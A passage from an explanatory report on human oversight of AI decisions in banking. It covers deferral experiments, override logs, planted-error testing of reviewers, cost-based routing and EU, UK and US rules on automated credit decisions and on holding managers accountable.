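| People decide everything with a rough three-level signal from the AI | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |

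Dividing the cases between people and the AI produced better results than leaving them all to either one. Showing people the AI's estimates for their share of the cases added almost nothing, because those estimates were too uncertain to be of much use. Having a person approve every case, as many banks' human-in-the-loop rules require, produced a worse result than leaving the person out.

The participants' main error was overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. They also calculated that a statistical formula combining each person's own assessment with the AI's could reach 75.3% accuracy, so a bank with similar cases would gain little from combining them this way.

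The best division of work changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web and was 86.4% accurate on its own. Based on how people responded to the older AI, they predicted that giving people the 13.9% of cases where they should still do better would raise accuracy to only 86.7%, and that having people decide every case with the model's help would lower it to 83.0%. Some of the model's apparent errors were also due to problems with the official answers, which were wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 cases the researchers checked.

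Fact-checking differs from lending in ways that probably favour the machine. The participants had no training and no private knowledge of the subject. The experiment also counted every error equally.

### Learning to defer

An AI's uncertainty is a reason to involve a person only if the person is likely to do better. Computer scientists working on *learning to defer* train a system to make that comparison, using records of the correct answers and people's past decisions. The system refers a case to a person when it predicts that the person will be more accurate. If the AI has an estimated 80% chance of being right about a local bakery, but officers who know the district are right about such businesses 90% of the time, the bakery should go to an officer. If the AI has an estimated 65% chance of being right about an applicant with a tangled credit history, and officers get 55% of such cases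 right, the AI should keep the case.

At the car lender, sending loans to the underwriters solely because the machine's predictions were uncertain would have given them the cases they handled worst. The 60% catch rate in the 10,000-case example is an assumption that a bank would have to test on its own staff.

Learning to defer needs many records of how people decide, and those records can go out of date because staff leave and because someone who gets only difficult cases may work differently from someone who gets a mixture. Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier research on this method for ignoring how people react to the division of work and to the AI's advice. In their experiment, participants would have been expected to score 61% on the statements the AI rated as likely to be false, based on their unaided results. They scored 73% when they were shown a signal of the AI's rating.

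### When the model is confidently wrong

Sending the AI's low-confidence cases to a human can work only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This method doesn't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, because nobody reviews those cases.

A model can be wrong even when it seems certain, for several reasons. If it reads yen as dollars, it will calculate a precise answer from the wrong figure. A fraudster can prepare an application that looks entirely normal. In the broken-leg exception, the fact that should overturn the prediction is missing from the model's data, so it cannot lower the model's confidence.

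Changed market conditions are more dangerous because they can affect many cases at once. In the 10,000-case example, the 9,000 confident decisions contain 200 errors. If a recession triples that number to 600, the bank's total errors after review rise from 320 to 720. The reviewers still get 1,000 cases and may notice nothing unusual. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate an AI as conditions slowly shift, by comparing its estimates with actual outcomes, though a lender learns those outcomes slowly.

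With language models, confidence is also hard to measure. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe fabricated answers that sound fluent and authoritative and look just like correct ones. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was 73.3% accurate when they used the probabilities it internally assigned to the words "true" and "false", but only 67.5% when they asked it to state a probability. Those internal probabilities are not readily available from newer reasoning models.

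A bank that sends its model's uncertain cases to reviewers can also send them a random sample of the cases the model is confident about. In a sample of 200, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find about three in normal times and eight after errors had tripled. This would correct few cases, but the increase would warn the bank that the model's confidence had become less reliable.

### Routing by the cost of an error

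Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who also founded a machine-learning hedge fund, proposed in 2016 that people decide what to automate by considering how likely errors are and how much they would cost. In lending, confidence measures the likelihood of an error, and the size of the loan gives some idea of the cost. Dhar says in NYU Stern's *In a feature article, Professor Vasant Dhar discusses artificial intelligence* (2016) that he based the framework on 25 years of building prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports.

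In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar plots decisions by their predictability and cost per error. A rising line called the "automation frontier" separates the decisions suited to machines from those suited to people. The more an error costs, the more predictable a decision must be before a machine should take it over. Heavier regulation raises the cost of errors and moves a decision towards people.

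For example, a bank that accepted an average loss of $20 per automated decision could tolerate a 4% error rate if each error cost $500, but only 0.04% if each cost $50,000. The table shows roughly where the four kinds of bank decision fall on Dhar's chart. Each kind includes some work suited to automation and some suited to human judgement.

| Kind | Decision | Predictability | Cost of one error | Who decides |
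|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Ordinary flat, small mortgage | High | Moderate | Machine, with random checks |
| Valuation | Toll road | Low | High | Person |
| Lending | Credit card | Fairly high | Low for the bank | Machine |
| Lending | Large corporate loan | Low | High | Person |
| Investment | Splitting an order into small trades | Fairly high in normal markets | Low | Machine, within limits |
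| Investment | Buying a company to hold for years | Low | High | Person |
| Risk | Daily VaR calculation | Fairly high in calm markets | Moderate | Machine |
| Risk | Weight of a recession in provisions | Low | High | Person |

The chart can be misleading when one fault repeats, as it did across Knight Capital's many small trades. The relevant cost is the total for every error the system could make before someone stopped it.

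When neither a person nor a machine can forecast well and an error would be ruinous, lending less may be sensible. A bank can also reduce the loss from an error by making the decision easier to reverse. For example, it could start a new cardholder with a limit of $500 instead of $5,000 and raise it after six months of payments, or release a building loan in stages.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones, but they report no trial of whether this reduces errors. A fixed boundary also encourages evasion. If loans above $1 million go to a committee, some officers will offer a customer two loans of $600,000 instead of one of $1.2 million, so the bank has to apply the limit to everything that a borrower and its related companies owe.

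### Override logs

Banks can improve any of these workflows if they learn how well their reviewers perform. One way to learn this is to have reviewers write down their reason each time they override the AI. A useful record includes the AI's answer, the reviewer's answer before and after seeing it, the evidence for the change, and whether the AI already had that evidence.

The entry should also contain a prediction that someone can check soon, such as "The hospital contract will bring in $40,000 a month from June." The bank can check this long before it knows whether the loan will default, but it could never show that "strong management" was false. A bank with too few overrides to compare default rates could still use these predictions to learn which officers' reasons prove correct.

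Logs have a serious gap when an officer overrides the AI to refuse a loan, because the bank cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid. For small loans, a bank could fill this gap by approving a few of the refused applications at random and recording whether the borrowers repay. This would cost money, as the car lender's experiment did when it assigned applications to the less profitable group.

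Having to write reasons may also discourage people from overriding the AI. A tired officer will accept its answer if that takes one click and rejecting it means writing a page. The bank can reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons on a random share of acceptances. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often as they tire or as cases become more complex, because that may mean they have stopped checking. A falling override rate can also mean that the AI has improved, so the bank needs other evidence to tell which has happened.

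### Planting errors to test reviewers

A bank can plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. If a reviewer finds 15 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is about 30%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from roughly 19% to 44%.

Planting errors also helps the bank estimate how many real errors there were. If a reviewer catches 30% of the planted errors and 120 real ones, there were probably about 400 real errors. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and a misplaced decimal point is easier to plant than an overly optimistic view of an industry. The bank should also include old cases in which the AI was right, because a test made only of errors would not show how many right answers the reviewer wrongly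 changes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job better. A reviewer whose bonus depended on finding planted errors might look for signs of planting and examine the borrower less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues based these proposals on research in related fields and did not test them on bankers. Any bank that tries them must remove every planted error before it can affect a real loan.

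### One corporate loan from application to audit

A hypothetical loan shows how these designs can fit together. A packaging company asks a bank for $25 million to build a factory. An AI agent collects the company's accounts, tax records and existing debts, and links each figure to the page it came from. Ordinary software checks the totals, the currencies and whether the debts belong to the whole group or one subsidiary. An analyst compares the most important figures with the original documents, because every later calculation depends on them.

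The analyst then visits the company and learns that its largest customer, which provides 40% of sales, has not renewed its contract. Before seeing the AI's rating, the analyst estimates a 2.5% chance that the company will default in the next year and records that figure. The AI works separately and estimates 1%. The bank expects to lose 40% of the loan in a default, so its expected loss is $250,000 on the analyst's estimate and $100,000 on the AI's. It would earn about $200,000 a year from the loan after other costs, so the loan is worth making only on the AI's estimate.

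The gap is wide enough that the bank's rules require a third opinion. The case goes to a credit officer who earns nothing from approving it, in line with Mitchell and colleagues' advice to separate reviewers from people who benefit. The officer sees both estimates and the evidence for each, but not which came from the AI. The only material difference is the unrenewed contract, which is not in the accounts. The officer therefore accepts 2.5% and records the reason and a prediction that the customer will either renew by March or take its business elsewhere.

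A loan of this size would go to the credit committee even if the two estimates had agreed and the AI had been certain. The committee asks what evidence would change its mind, a question Mitchell and colleagues recommend for high-stakes approvals. It agrees to lend if the company pledges its existing factory as collateral. After an independent valuation, the bank expects to lose only 25% of the loan in a default, which lowers the expected loss to about $156,000. The committee writes down why it considers that expected loss acceptable.

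The AI agent can prepare the contract but has no authority to release money. Software compares the final terms with those the committee approved, and a person outside the lending team authorises payment. The bank pays in stages as the building progresses. Afterwards the AI monitors the company's accounts and alerts the analyst if sales fall below an agreed level or March passes without a renewal.

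A year later, auditors who had no part in the loan examine it along with a random sample of others, including refusals and cases in which everyone agreed. They compare the analyst's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final decision with what has happened since. Too few such borrowers default within a year to compare the analysts with the AI from defaults alone, but if each of 300 files contains three dated predictions, the auditors can check 900. They may find that analysts are usually right about customers they have visited but no better than the AI about the outlook for an industry. The bank could then let analysts change the AI's rating because of what they learned on a visit, but require a second opinion when they want to change it because of the industry's outlook.

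## Legal rules that give people a role in individual decisions

The bank in the packaging example chose to involve an analyst, a credit officer and a committee. For some decisions, the law limits that choice. European rules on bank capital require people to review what rating models produce. Data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. American law allows software to refuse a loan but requires the lender to give its reasons.

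### Ratings that determine a bank's capital

European banks must fund part of their lending with capital, and riskier loans require more of it. A bank may measure the risk with its own models if its supervisor agrees. These models assign each borrower to a grade. For example, borrowers in grade 4 might have a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and those in grade 5 a 2% chance.

Article 174 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, requires banks to complement the statistical models they use to rate borrowers with "human judgement and human oversight". Reviewers must look for errors caused by a model's weaknesses and consider relevant information that the model leaves out. The bank must also document how it combines their judgement with the model's results. The article originally applied only if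 a bank used statistical models. A 2024 amendment made models compulsory for these ratings and left the clause on human judgement unchanged, so a bank that rates its own borrowers must now use both a model and human judgement.

Bahrain's central bank has a similar clause in its rulebook. The bank says that mechanical ratings can avoid some of the errors that individual raters make, but that a model using limited information makes errors of its own. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg argument, except that Meehl expected cases where a model lacks crucial information to be rare.

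Staff can apply judgement to a rating in three ways, according to European Banking Authority guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017). For the packaging company, an analyst might score the quality of its management, and the model would use that score as a variable. The analyst might correct an input, such as last year's sales if they included a one-off order. Or the analyst might leave the inputs unchanged and move the company from grade 4 to grade 5 because its largest customer has not renewed. Correcting an input and changing the grade both count as overrides.

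Under Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank must define when staff may override a rating and who approves the change. It must record each override and who was responsible, and later analyse how the loans performed, both overall and for each person. Suppose an officer moves 200 borrowers into a grade with a 2% annual default rate, and nine default within a year instead of the expected four. Chance alone would produce nine or more defaults about one time in fifty, which suggests poor judgement. But a bank with 50 such officers should expect about one of them to have a result this bad by chance. The result is therefore enough to justify reviewing the officer's files, but not withdrawing the officer's authority.

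The bank also has to find out whether overrides help overall. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, an online reference for risk managers, describes comparing the model's performance before and after staff change its results. If overrides make the results significantly less accurate, the bank has to correct how staff use overrides. If staff override the model very often, the bank should improve the model.

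For machine-learning models, the ECB's guide to internal models (2026) expects staff to understand in depth which factors produced a rating before they change it, and to record what they knew that the model did not and why it mattered. The bank must explain the model's results to them accurately enough for them to act on. An officer who sees only the grade could hardly meet these expectations.

People also use judgement before any rating exists. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017) asks banks to check that each factor in a model affects the result in a way that makes economic sense. Staff may also have decided which past borrowers to label as unlikely to pay, and a model trained on those labels learns to predict the staff's opinions. The ECB therefore expects banks to check regularly that staff label similar borrowers the same way.

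For consumer loans, the wording of Article 174 seems to allow a bank to put a model's ratings into effect first and have people review them afterwards. For corporate borrowers, Article 173 requires an independent party, one that does not benefit directly from the lending, to complete or approve the rating. These articles concern ratings rather than loans, but they affect lending because banks must also use the ratings when they approve credit.

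The same regulation gives people a firmer role in valuing property. For a bank to count a building as collateral when it calculates its capital, an independent and qualified valuer must appraise it. Under the amendment on EUR-Lex, a model may then monitor property values and identify buildings that need a new valuation. A valuer must review any building whose value seems to have fallen materially relative to the market. For loans above €3 million, or above 5% of the bank's own funds, a valuer must review the property at least every three years. The American rule on automated valuations described earlier has no such requirement.

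### When software may decide about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article protects people, not companies, so it would cover a baker who borrows in her own name but not a packaging company. It doesn't apply to the valuation of a toll road or the purchase of a bond.

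The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits software from making significant decisions about people on its own, even if nobody complains. Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that meets one of these exceptions can therefore lawfully automate consumer lending completely, but a refused applicant must be able to reach someone who can reconsider the case.

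The contract exception may not cover a decision that a clerk could have made, because a regulator may conclude that automation was convenient but not necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a bank could use the exception even where a person could have decided. The proposal is separate from the AI omnibus, the package of changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it takes effect. Until then, the wording that the court interpreted in 2023 applies.

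### Why a score can be a decision

The 2023 ruling came from a loan refusal in Germany. A lender refused a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

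OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who sided with SCHUFA. OQ then appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

The CJEU applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score like SCHUFA's. SCHUFA's software clearly produced the score automatically. As for the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers with a low score in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

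The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank would have to explain an automated refusal but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The applicant could then be left without an explanation they were entitled to. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

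The ruling did not declare SCHUFA's business illegal. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had been decisive in OQ's case, and if so, whether an exception applied and SCHUFA had met its conditions. The ruling gives no percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants would almost certainly be drawing strongly on it, but one that looks at each file and refuses 60 might not be.

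The court's reasoning may extend to scores that a bank calculates itself. If the bank's officers nearly always follow the score, it determines who gets a loan, even though an officer formally makes the decision. But the argument about the gap is weaker here, because the bank has the model and can explain it.

### What the refused applicant may learn

A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who don't know the reasons for it. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. When the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, the company invoked trade secrecy.

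The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a hypothetical applicant that she would have passed if her file had not included an unpaid debt of €900. If she had already paid that debt, she would know what to contest.

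If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A claim of secrecy is no longer enough on its own to settle the matter, as it nearly was in OQ's case.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on those who build and use "high-risk" AI systems. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The list doesn't cover lending to companies, valuing securities or trading, so the Act's rules on human oversight don't apply to most of a bank's largest decisions.

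Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found them poor at it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that builds its own scoring system has both sets of duties.

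The EU AI Act does not require anyone to approve each credit score. This appears deliberate, because the Act does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it in certain uses of biometric identification, such as face recognition. A bank could therefore comply by having a person supervise the system without approving each score (a "human on the loop"), provided that person can really intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the loan.

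These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act as adopted also exempted most systems in use before the starting date unless their design later changed significantly.

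The Act's preamble excludes AI that banks use to calculate capital requirements, such as rating models. But banks must also use their ratings when they approve loans, so the same model may help decide whether a consumer gets credit. The ECB notes that the Act could therefore affect rating models.

### Britain permits what the EU restricts

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the British Act generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The stricter approach still applies in Britain to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about someone's health.

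A British bank can therefore let software refuse a personal loan without showing that this was necessary for the contract. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The human role thus moves to after the decision, and begins only if the applicant asks.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, the bank has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Britain left the EU, though they may take it into account. So it is less certain in Britain than in the EU that a credit agency's score counts as a decision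 in its own right.

### American law requires reasons

The United States has no general federal rule that a person must take part in a credit decision, but lenders must explain refusals under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, citing internal policies or a failure to reach the required score is not enough.

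The duty reaches further than Article 22 in covering business credit as well as consumer credit, although larger companies generally have to ask for the reasons in writing. It applies in the same way whether a committee or a program made the decision.

The duty to give the actual reasons for a refusal can restrict a lender's choice of model more than a requirement for a signature would. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of a pattern in her card purchases. The lender may not pick "insufficient income" from a list because it is the closest option. It has to work out what actually lowered the score, which is difficult when the model combines thousands of variables, like the one at the Zhejiang lender. If it can't, the refusal breaks the law even if the model's estimate was right. A lender that can identify the actual reasons can comply without anyone having seen the application.

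The guidance on this duty has become less settled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 explaining that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects, so a lender should check that a circular still stands before relying on it. The duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation, which the bureau cannot cancel by withdrawing guidance.

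### A clerk who approves 300 scores a day

Suppose a bank employs a clerk to confirm its consumer credit decisions. The clerk sees each applicant's name, the score and a recommended decision, and handles 300 cases in a seven-hour day, or one every 84 seconds. The clerk changes two of the 6,000 decisions reviewed in a month.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This clerk may have the authority but doesn't have the data. If an applicant's largest recorded debt actually belongs to someone with the same name, the application will look like any other on the clerk's screen. The bank would struggle to persuade a regulator that the clerk was making the decisions.

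The low number of changes does not prove this by itself, because the model may make few mistakes. Asking the clerk to explain ten decisions from the previous day, or planting errors among the 300, would be more informative.

The rules have different consequences for the clerk's job:

| Rule | What the clerk would need | If the bank removed the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Requirements Regulation | An understanding of what drives the rating, and access to information the model lacks | Someone would still have to review the model's ratings, though not necessarily each one in advance |
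| GDPR, Article 22 | Time, evidence and authority to reach a different decision | Lawful only under an exception, with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Competence, training, and the power to disregard the score | Lawful if suitable people oversee the system |
| UK Act of 2025 | Enough influence for the involvement to be meaningful | Generally lawful, with human intervention on request |
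| US Regulation B | Nothing | Lawful if the bank gives specific and accurate reasons |

The bank could give the clerk a real role by sending them only the applications that the software would refuse. If 60 of the 300 scores fall below the cut-off, the software could approve the other 240, and the clerk would have seven minutes for each possible refusal. That is enough time to open the credit report and perhaps telephone the applicant. The 240 approvals would still be automated decisions, but the contract exception probably fits them better than it fits refusals, because these applicants asked for the loan and have little reason to object. This arrangement protects applicants from wrong refusals, but it doesn't protect the bank, or applicants who will be unable to repay, from wrong approvals.

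### Do these rules only produce signatures?

Critics of such rules say that a bank will comply as cheaply as it can, by paying someone to approve the machine's decisions without examining them. The experiments described earlier, in which reviewers often accepted a machine's wrong answers, support this criticism. Requiring a signature can also shift blame from the managers who set the pace of work to the clerk who had 84 seconds to review the decision.

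Article 22 of the GDPR gives banks an incentive to have staff approve automated decisions without reviewing them. A bank that admits its decisions are fully automated needs an exception to the article's ban on such decisions and must give applicants the right to contest them. It avoids both requirements if it can present a clerk's unexamined approval as a human decision. The applicant then has fewer rights than if the bank had admitted the automation, and the decision is no better.

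The legal test is whether a person influences the decision, not just whether one is present. In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated the score as the decision, even though a separate company took the final decision, because the score nearly always determined the outcome. The requirement in Article 172 to analyse overrides person by person works in a similar way, because the analysis will identify officers who never change anything or whose changes make ratings worse. These tests work only if somebody applies them. A data protection authority has to ask not only whether the bank has a reviewer, but also how often the reviewer disagrees with the score, on what evidence, and with what results.

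A right to human review after a refusal also avoids much of the problem with routine approval, because applicants choose which cases are reviewed. Suppose a model refuses 10,000 people, 400 of them wrongly. If 30% of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, and 5% of the others do, the bank receives 600 requests, of which 120 concern mistakes. That is one in five, compared with one in 25 among all refusals. The applicant may also provide something new, such as proof that a debt was paid, which gives the reviewer information the model didn't have.

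In this illustration, however, 280 of the 400 never ask. They may not know they can, or may assume the computer was right. People who are used to dealing with banks are probably more likely to complain. Good explanations of the kind required in the Dun & Bradstreet case would help more of them recognise a mistake. For the rest, the bank has to look for wrong refusals itself, for instance by reviewing a random sample of applicants who did not complain.

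## How supervisors hold banks and their managers responsible

Most people whom a bank wrongly refuses never complain, so supervisors have to make someone answer if the bank doesn't look for such mistakes itself. A common argument holds that nobody can answer for a decision unless a person made it:

1. Someone must answer for every high-stakes decision.
2. Only a person who judged the case can answer for it.
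3. So a person must judge every high-stakes case.

If somebody must answer for a large loan, and only the person who judged the case can do so, then a bank must not let software make such a loan by itself, however accurate the software is. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though Air Canada came close to doing so in a case it lost. The second premise is much less secure.

That claim is most plausible when answering for a decision means explaining it. A loan officer who met the applicant can say why she refused him, while her manager can only read her notes. But people also answer for a decision by correcting it or accepting a penalty, and they can do both even if someone else made the decision.

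### Managers who answer for decisions they never saw

Suppose a head of consumer lending manages 200 loan officers, who decide 400,000 applications a year. She reads perhaps fifty files. If the officers have refused sound applicants for years, the regulator will ask how she trained them, what targets she set and what she did about complaints. She can answer these questions without having judged any of the cases. She would face much the same questions if software had replaced the officers.

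A defender of the argument can reply that somebody below the manager judged each case, whereas with software nobody did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that if a machine learns its own rules and nobody could have predicted what it would do, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the result.

Others can fairly blame a manager who lets an unpredictable system grant loans, as they could if she let an untrained temp approve mortgages. She may not be at fault if she tested the system properly and it still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, or if a well-trained officer made a strange mistake. In both cases, the bank still has to put things right for the customer.

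Regulators already penalise managers for systems they did not run. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. American securities rules similarly require the chief executive of a broker with direct access to exchanges to certify every year that the automatic controls on its orders comply with the rules, even though chief executives do not review individual orders.

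These cases suggest the weaker claim that people can answer for a decision if they knew enough about how it would be made and had enough control over it. A manager can meet that condition for car loans by testing the software on 140,000 of them and tracking the defaults. She can hardly meet it at the hypothetical bank with 300 large corporate borrowers, of whom about three default each year. With so few defaults, she could not show that it was reasonable to rely on the software alone, and would need someone to examine each case. The responsibility argument therefore supports human decisions on rare, large loans, but only because the bank lacks the evidence to justify leaving them to software.

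### The moral crumple zone

Having a person approve every case can also make responsibility less fair, because that person may be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on the belief that the valve was shut and took much of the blame for the accident.

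The bank clerk who confirms 300 credit decisions a day is in a similar position. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, the clerk confirms about 240 wrong decisions a month under their own name and has no way to find most of them.

Someone close to a failure sometimes deserves part of the blame. The Citigroup trader could have read the warnings before dismissing them, though the bank was responsible for the screen and the pop-up that made the mistake so easy to miss. To decide how much blame a reviewer deserves, an investigator has to find out what the reviewer could see, how long they had and whether they could have stopped the decision, because a signature on the file doesn't show any of this.

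### Named managers in Britain, boards in the EU

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is meant to place responsibility with people who have control. Each bank must give named senior managers responsibility for particular parts of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those parts, regulators can penalise the manager only if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

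If a bank's lending model unlawfully refuses thousands of customers, the bank has broken the law, but whether the responsible manager is penalised personally is likely to depend on how they oversaw the model. A manager who commissioned an independent test, set a limit on refusals that would trigger a review, and acted when the limit was reached is unlikely to face a personal penalty. A manager who bought the model, kept the supplier's settings and left the monthly reports unread is likely to face one. Pointing to a clerk who clicked "approve" would not help either manager much.

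The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could cause serious harm, including those who approve a trading algorithm before the firm uses it or check that it still complies with the rules. The firm must confirm every year that these staff are fit for the job. It therefore knows who is responsible for the algorithm, even though nobody approves its trades.

In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, issued a statement on the use of AI by firms that provide investment services to ordinary investors. ESMA said that a firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. It therefore accepts that AI tools may make decisions, but it expects the management body to understand how the firm uses AI.

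Such rules work only if managers can find out what their systems do. According to the 2026 survey described earlier, far fewer British firms had a deep technical understanding of the AI they bought than of the AI they built. British regulators have also penalised few managers under the regime, so it is not yet clear what steps they would consider reasonable for an AI system that changes whenever its supplier updates it.

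### What American supervisors expect of models

American supervisors have concentrated on how a bank tests and controls its models. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. It deals with *model risk*, the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Even an accurate model can be dangerous if it is used for the wrong purpose. For example, a score that predicts which customers will answer an advertisement would be a poor guide to which of them will repay a loan.

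Under the guidance, a bank should do more work on more important models. A model's importance depends on how much business it affects and what the bank uses it for. A bank may need to do little more than list and monitor a minor model, while a model that sets limits for millions of cards needs much closer scrutiny.

The main safeguard is *effective challenge*, which means critical review by experts who have the knowledge to find a model's faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get the model changed. Suppose a bank trained its credit card model only on years of low unemployment. A reviewer needs enough expertise to see why this matters. If her bonus depends on the model's launch, she has a reason to keep quiet, and if nobody has to listen to her, the bank can launch the model unchanged. Having a review team does not guarantee effective challenge. JPMorgan had a valuation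 control group at the time of the London Whale losses, but the SEC judged it ineffective.

*Validation* tests whether a model performs as it should. Reviewers examine its design, including its assumptions, data and the judgements that went into it, and compare its estimates with what later happened. If a model depends heavily on expert opinion, the comparison also tests the experts' judgement. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If they urgently need it sooner, they can restrict its use or monitor it more closely until they have validated it.

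Monitoring continues after that because customers and markets change. A bank whose model has deteriorated may add an overlay, adjust the model or rebuild it. The same principles apply to a model from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

The guidance also covers the risk that several models will fail together because they share data or assumptions. But each bank can check only its own models. If twenty banks buy the same model, each could follow the guidance and still not know that the other nineteen would sell on the same day.

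The reviewers are responsible for how well they examine the model, and no one has to judge each loan. This fits the claim that people can be responsible for decisions they understood and controlled in advance.

### Guidance without penalties

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business that community banks usually don't.

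The guidance is not binding on banks of any size. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners may not, for example, criticise a bank solely because it never validates its card model. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe way.

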